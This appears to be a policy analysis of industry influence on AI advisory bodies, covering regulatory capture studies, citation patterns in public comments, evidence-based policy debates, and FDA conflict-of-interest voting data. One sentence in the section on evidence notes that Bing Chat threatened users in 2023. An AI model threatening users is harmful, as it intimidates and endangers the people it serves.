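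The government has lost skilled people. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Lind's planned departure would further deplete the administration's technology staff. Lind had been a senior adviser to Sean Cairncross, the cyber director who now helps lead work on the White House accord with AI companies. By early October, Lind was working on cybersecurity and strategic risk at OpenAI, one of the companies that signed the accord. The Safety Institute lost Kelly and then had no stable leadership for much of 2026.

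Company job offers only partly explain the departures. The Revolving Door Project accepts that the Trump administration's cuts may have pushed out career officials who wanted to stay, and Ball had left government 11 months before he joined OpenAI. Financial News (2026) reports that academics and policy experts worry about the effect on future regulation. That worry is reasonable for the government's small testing centre, where losing two or three specialists could delay an evaluation. But nobody has measured how much these departures have changed officials' advice.

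Former officials could also bring safety expertise to the companies. This could do more good than another government report, because a company can change how it trains a model without waiting for a law. Ball's team is supposed to work on OpenAI's internal governance, and Lind's job includes strategic risk. But Kelly went to work on beneficial uses, Meyer on government business and Huang on computing power, none of which is mainly about preventing a catastrophe. There is no public example yet of OpenAI or Anthropic delaying a model or changing a test because a former official told it to.

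## What studies have found about industry influence on AI policy advice

AI advisory bodies rarely publish their members' votes or drafts, so researchers have mostly studied industry influence through public comments, hearings, news reports and interviews. Anyone can comment when a US agency plans a rule or wants information, and some scholars fear "information capture", in which companies gain control of a decision by sending more technical material than anyone else can produce or check. The newest of these studies, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), looked for signs of this in comments on AI.

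### Who brings evidence to regulators

Tran and colleagues gathered 40 requests for comment on AI from 10 federal agencies, keeping only those that led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The requests drew 13,698 comments, and the researchers analysed 2,664 of them. Most of the comments they dropped were under two pages, and individuals wrote about 80% of those. They then used an AI model to extract the citations. When tested on hand-labelled comments, the model found 81–90% of the citations, but about a fifth of what it returned was wrong.

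| Commenter | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles cited, relative to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | 2.5 | 0.6 times |
| Companies | 4.0 | 1 |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 6.7 | No clear difference |
| Government bodies | 8.6 | 5.6 times |
| Civil society groups | 9.3 | 3.4 times |
| Universities | 9.6 | About 8 times |

Companies mostly cited websites. Trade associations, which often speak for the same companies, cited legal sources about three times as often as companies did, so companies may be leaving legal arguments to the associations. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone are probably not a means of information capture.

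The researchers had also expected companies to rely unusually heavily on their own work. About half of the company comments did cite it, but other groups did much the same. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55% of all self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were companies. Universities' own work made up 40% of the research they cited, compared with 16% for companies, although the researchers write in one passage that businesses refer to their own research most often. Companies did stand out for citing their own preprints, which had not been through peer review. These made up 64% of companies' self-citations, compared with 39% for universities.

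Citation counts miss unpublished information, which often includes a company's most valuable knowledge. A company that withheld its worst test results would also cite very little. The study therefore provides good evidence that companies aren't overwhelming regulators with references, but almost none about what they withhold. It also didn't separate comments on catastrophic risk from the rest.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers" because the groups cite many kinds of sources. That seems generous, since a campaign group can cite laws, papers and websites that all support the same position.

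The researchers also could not tell whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the requests never led to one. An earlier study they describe, by Alexander Love, examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. An agency may cite a comment mainly to protect itself in court.

### How companies reach policymakers

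Comments are only one route of industry influence, and perhaps a minor one. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, has the fullest list of the others. The team held 17 interviews in January and February 2024, two with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation. They contacted nobody who worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. They showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most at the time.

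| Channel | Interviews naming it, of 17 | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Steering officials towards some problems and solutions, for example by warning of a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbying, private meetings and dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Funding laboratories or lending computing power, which affects what researchers study |
| Information management | 9 | Withholding facts about models, or publicising only flattering ones |
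| Status | 7 | Benefiting from officials' deference to famous executives and engineers |
| Media capture | 7 | Paying for sponsored articles and co-hosting events with news outlets |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Giving campaign money or prestigious speaking invitations |
| Information overload | 1 | Sending more than officials can assess |
| Procedural obstruction | 1 | Slowing down the bodies that write standards |

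These numbers show what experts thought was important, not how much any channel changed policy. The sample was small and not random, and it included nobody from the main companies who could give another account. Still, only one expert mentioned information overload, which fits what Tran and colleagues found two years later. Nine mentioned information management, which counting citations can't detect.

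A European researcher thought that too many industry members on advisory councils could enable capture, and Wei and colleagues point to the Homeland Security board as a case to consider.

They count industry influence as regulatory capture only if it leads to a policy that harms the public interest. By that test, most of the experts did not think American AI policy had been captured. The experts worried mainly about weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using rules to keep out competitors, although that is what many people in the AI debate mean by "capture". *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Dean Ball, who later joined OpenAI, argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for such rules. Ball adds that lawyers, health care companies, universities and the media would also pressure a central AI regulator, because AI threatens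 their income. An advisory body that replaced its AI executives with people from these groups would still have members with a financial stake in AI policy.

One former congressional staffer described a form of industry influence that would be especially hard to police. Companies can find people who already agree with them and help those people be heard, without paying anyone to change their mind. An adviser promoted this way would be sincere and have nothing to declare.

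A later study counted reported events instead of relying on experts' impressions. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues searched news articles published around large international AI events and found 249 instances of what they classed as capture. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the researchers identified 27 established patterns and compared the methods with those of tobacco, drug and oil companies. The most common categories were influencing public debate and getting round existing law, and the most common justification was that regulation stifles innovation.

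Birhane and colleagues also rank the shaping of debate near the top, and their use of a different method makes the finding more credible. But they define capture much more broadly than Wei and colleagues do, including disputed readings of copyright and labour law. News coverage also misses quiet influence, such as a committee member persuading colleagues to delete a sentence. Birhane and colleagues call the situation an emergency, whereas Wei and colleagues warned against declaring that capture had already happened. The count of 249 instances shows that attempts are widespread, but not how many succeeded.

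Tran and colleagues argue that industry has an enormous advantage in congressional testimony, citing *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), Rachel Leach's analysis of the Senate's AI oversight hearings in 2023 and 2024.

### Does demanding evidence favour delay?

Control over information matters most when policymakers want strong evidence before they act, as Governor Newsom did when he vetoed California's SB 1047. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, argue that this demand can defeat itself. Their reasoning has three steps:

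1. **The evidence is lopsided.** Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are also hard to measure, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens.
2. **Waiting helps whoever controls the evidence.** Tobacco and fossil fuel companies put off regulation for years by calling for more research.
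3. **Governments should therefore start with rules that produce evidence.**

The third step depends on a distinction between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI (such as a ban on releasing certain models), and process rules, which govern how they work (such as a duty to register a model, assess its risks or report accidents). Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt a reporting duty immediately, since the worst likely result is some unnecessary paperwork. They list 15 process measures. As of February 2025, Britain, Canada and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government AI institute.

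They also looked at who was asking for more evidence. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by 17 researchers, said the risks should meet a high standard of proof before governments adopt "highly committal" policy. Five of the 17 had company ties that the article did not disclose. One was a vice president at Meta, and the others included co-founders of AI and data companies. That October the authors added a note that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but still did not say which. The five included Fei-Fei Li, who later helped lead California's working group, and Joelle Pineau, who later sat on Canada's task force.

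Anyone can verify the lapse, and it is hard to excuse in an article written to influence policy. But it is weak evidence that the ties shaped the argument, because the other 12 authors signed the same text. The charge of delay also looks less convincing because Li and the article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, both later worked on the California report. That report backed published safety practices and incident reports, two measures Casper and colleagues want.

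The two camps agree more than their language suggests. Both would ask for more evidence to justify a ban than to justify a reporting duty. They would probably disagree about measures in between, such as requiring developers to get a licence before training a model.

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, disagrees with both and thinks governments should rarely write new laws for new technologies. He argues that legislators cannot know enough about a fast-changing field, so their laws rest on guesses that slow procedures make hard to correct. In his view, large companies have the most at stake and the expertise that regulators lack, so they help to shape the rules and end up better protected from competitors. His examples of overreaction include the printing press, elevators and comic books. He would rely instead on the general law of negligence, fraud and contract, which judges can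 apply to new cases.

This is a good argument against detailed technical rules, but a weaker one against a duty to report accidents, which requires little foresight. It is weakest on catastrophic risk, because courts mostly award damages after the harm, and no company could compensate for mass deaths. Dickinson's history also has the opposite flaw from the California group's, because he collects alarms that proved exaggerated.

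*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) presents a mathematical model of how a safety rule could backfire. In the model, one company creates a general-purpose AI system and another adapts it for a particular use. If the regulator sets a weak safety standard for the second company alone, the final product can end up less safe than with no rule, presumably because the creator does less safety work when it knows the other company must do some. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. The paper does not test the model on real companies, but it is relevant because three of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed said companies were pushing for rules on individual uses of AI instead of on general-purpose systems. More delay would not fix the problem in this model, which comes from setting a weak standard for the wrong company.

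### Safety language as a case against rules

Companies can use the state of safety research as a reason to delay regulation. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) describes how companies present model evaluations as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model reaches this ability, we will add these safeguards", but present the science of testing as too young to write into law. In a 2024 letter on SB 1047, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called the science's immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". In 2023, OpenAI had urged the US government to help the science mature.

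Together, these claims imply that the tests are good enough for self-regulation but not for legal duties. Research grants from companies and partnerships with government institutes add to the tests' prestige, which makes the voluntary system look sufficient. The two claims can both be true, because a company can revise its own tests in a week and a legislature can't rewrite a law that quickly, but the combination is very convenient for companies.

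Yew and Judge do not argue that the tests are useless or that companies are insincere. Their evidence, a set of quotations and policy documents, shows how companies argue but not whether they persuaded legislators. Their closest example of a result is Google's 2021 request that the EU leave open-source software out of the AI Act. The final law exempts much of it, though others wanted this too. Anthropic later supported SB 53, and Amodei now wants compulsory risk assessments, both of which fit the theory badly. An advisory body could test a company's position by asking whether the company would accept a legal requirement to run its own evaluations and publish the results.

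### What votes on drug committees show

None of these studies observes advisers making a decision. Such decisions are easier to study in American drug regulation, because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on new medicines and publishes both the votes and many of the members' financial interests. *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making* found that the agency acted in line with the votes in most cases between 2010 and 2021.

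In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) studied 1,379 members to see whether those with financial ties to the sponsor, the company seeking approval, voted in its favour more often than those with no ties. The study covers almost 16,000 votes at about 380 meetings over 15 years, according to the journal's publisher, the Milbank Memorial Fund (2016).

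The results are odds ratios. If a member with no ties is equally likely to vote for or against the sponsor, the odds of a favourable vote are 1 to 1. An odds ratio of 1.49 raises those odds to 1.49 to 1, a 60% chance (1.49 divided by 2.49). The last column shows the result of the same calculation for each group.

| Member's financial ties | Odds ratio | Chance of a vote for the sponsor, if it is 50% with no ties |
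|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| Sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 | 54% |
| Sponsor only | 1.49 | 60% |
| Seat on an advisory board, for the sponsor only | 4.97 | 83% |

The figure for members with ties to several companies is small enough to be due to chance, but the other two figures probably are not. These members voted much like members with no ties, so the number of ties was a poor guide to bias.

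Pham-Kanter's data can't fully explain this. Ties to rival companies may cancel out, or companies may compete to hire the best experts, who then judge drugs on their merits. *Experts and Financial Ties* (2016) examines the second idea using a voting model that estimates each member's skill separately from their bias. Companies may also pick advisers who already like their drug, in which case the money did not cause the vote. A biased member does not necessarily change the result. Gaffney (2015), in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, reports later research in which conflicts had little practical effect on the outcome of votes.

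There are good reasons to doubt that the pattern would hold for AI:

- **Interests may add up instead of cancelling out.** One company's new drug can take sales from another's, so a member with ties to both is pulled in two directions. A limit on training frontier models would affect most developers at once, and an investor with shares in ten of them would have ten reasons to oppose it.
- **The ties are stronger.** FDA voters are mostly outside experts with fees, grants or shares. Many industry members of AI bodies run the company concerned, so the bias could be larger than anything Pham-Kanter measured.
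- **The question is vaguer.** FDA members answer a set question about one product, with trial results in front of them. AI advisers usually agree a long text by consensus, and a member can influence it without ever casting a vote.

The first point matters most because it means a government can't assume a member with many investments is neutral. The finding about exclusive ties is more likely to carry over, since an executive's tie to an employer is highly exclusive.

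Committee members who represent the public can also have industry ties. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, examined 234 FDA meetings held between 2013 and 2022. (Kanter is the same researcher as Pham-Kanter.) At 38% of the meetings, a patient or consumer representative was active in a group that took money from drug companies, and at 11% the group took money from the sponsor itself. The true figures are probably higher, because the researchers treated a group as having no drug company donors if they could find none. They did not test whether these ties affected votes. The FDA's disclosure form covers such relationships in a section called "Other Involvements", which takes up about 2% of the form. A count of AI advisers by main job would miss these ties.

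### Should companies have seats at all?

The argument for seating companies on a commission is that they have information nobody else has about unreleased models, failed safety tests and accidents that never reached the press. Wei and colleagues, who studied regulatory capture, call industry participation essential for this reason. Industry members can also tell colleagues when a proposal would not work. But they gain or lose by the advice, so they may slant it without noticing. They can also steer a discussion towards technical details on which nobody else can challenge them.

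The studies support the claim that companies have relevant knowledge well, but give much less support to the conclusion that they should therefore have a seat on the commission. A company can share what it knows as a witness, and a law can require it to hand over documents. Nobody has measured whether companies disclose more to a body on which they sit. In the one setting where researchers have counted the documented evidence given to regulators, companies offered less of it than universities and civil society groups did.

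The worry about bias is better supported by measurements, but they come from medicine. No study has compared similar AI advisory bodies with and without industry members, or checked whether industry members reduced a report's coverage of catastrophic risk.

FDA committees compromise by letting industry representatives speak but not vote. This gives the committees most of the representatives' knowledge while removing the most direct way for a conflict of interest to affect decisions. The equivalent on an AI body that works by consensus would be to let company members answer questions and comment on drafts, but leave the writing to others.
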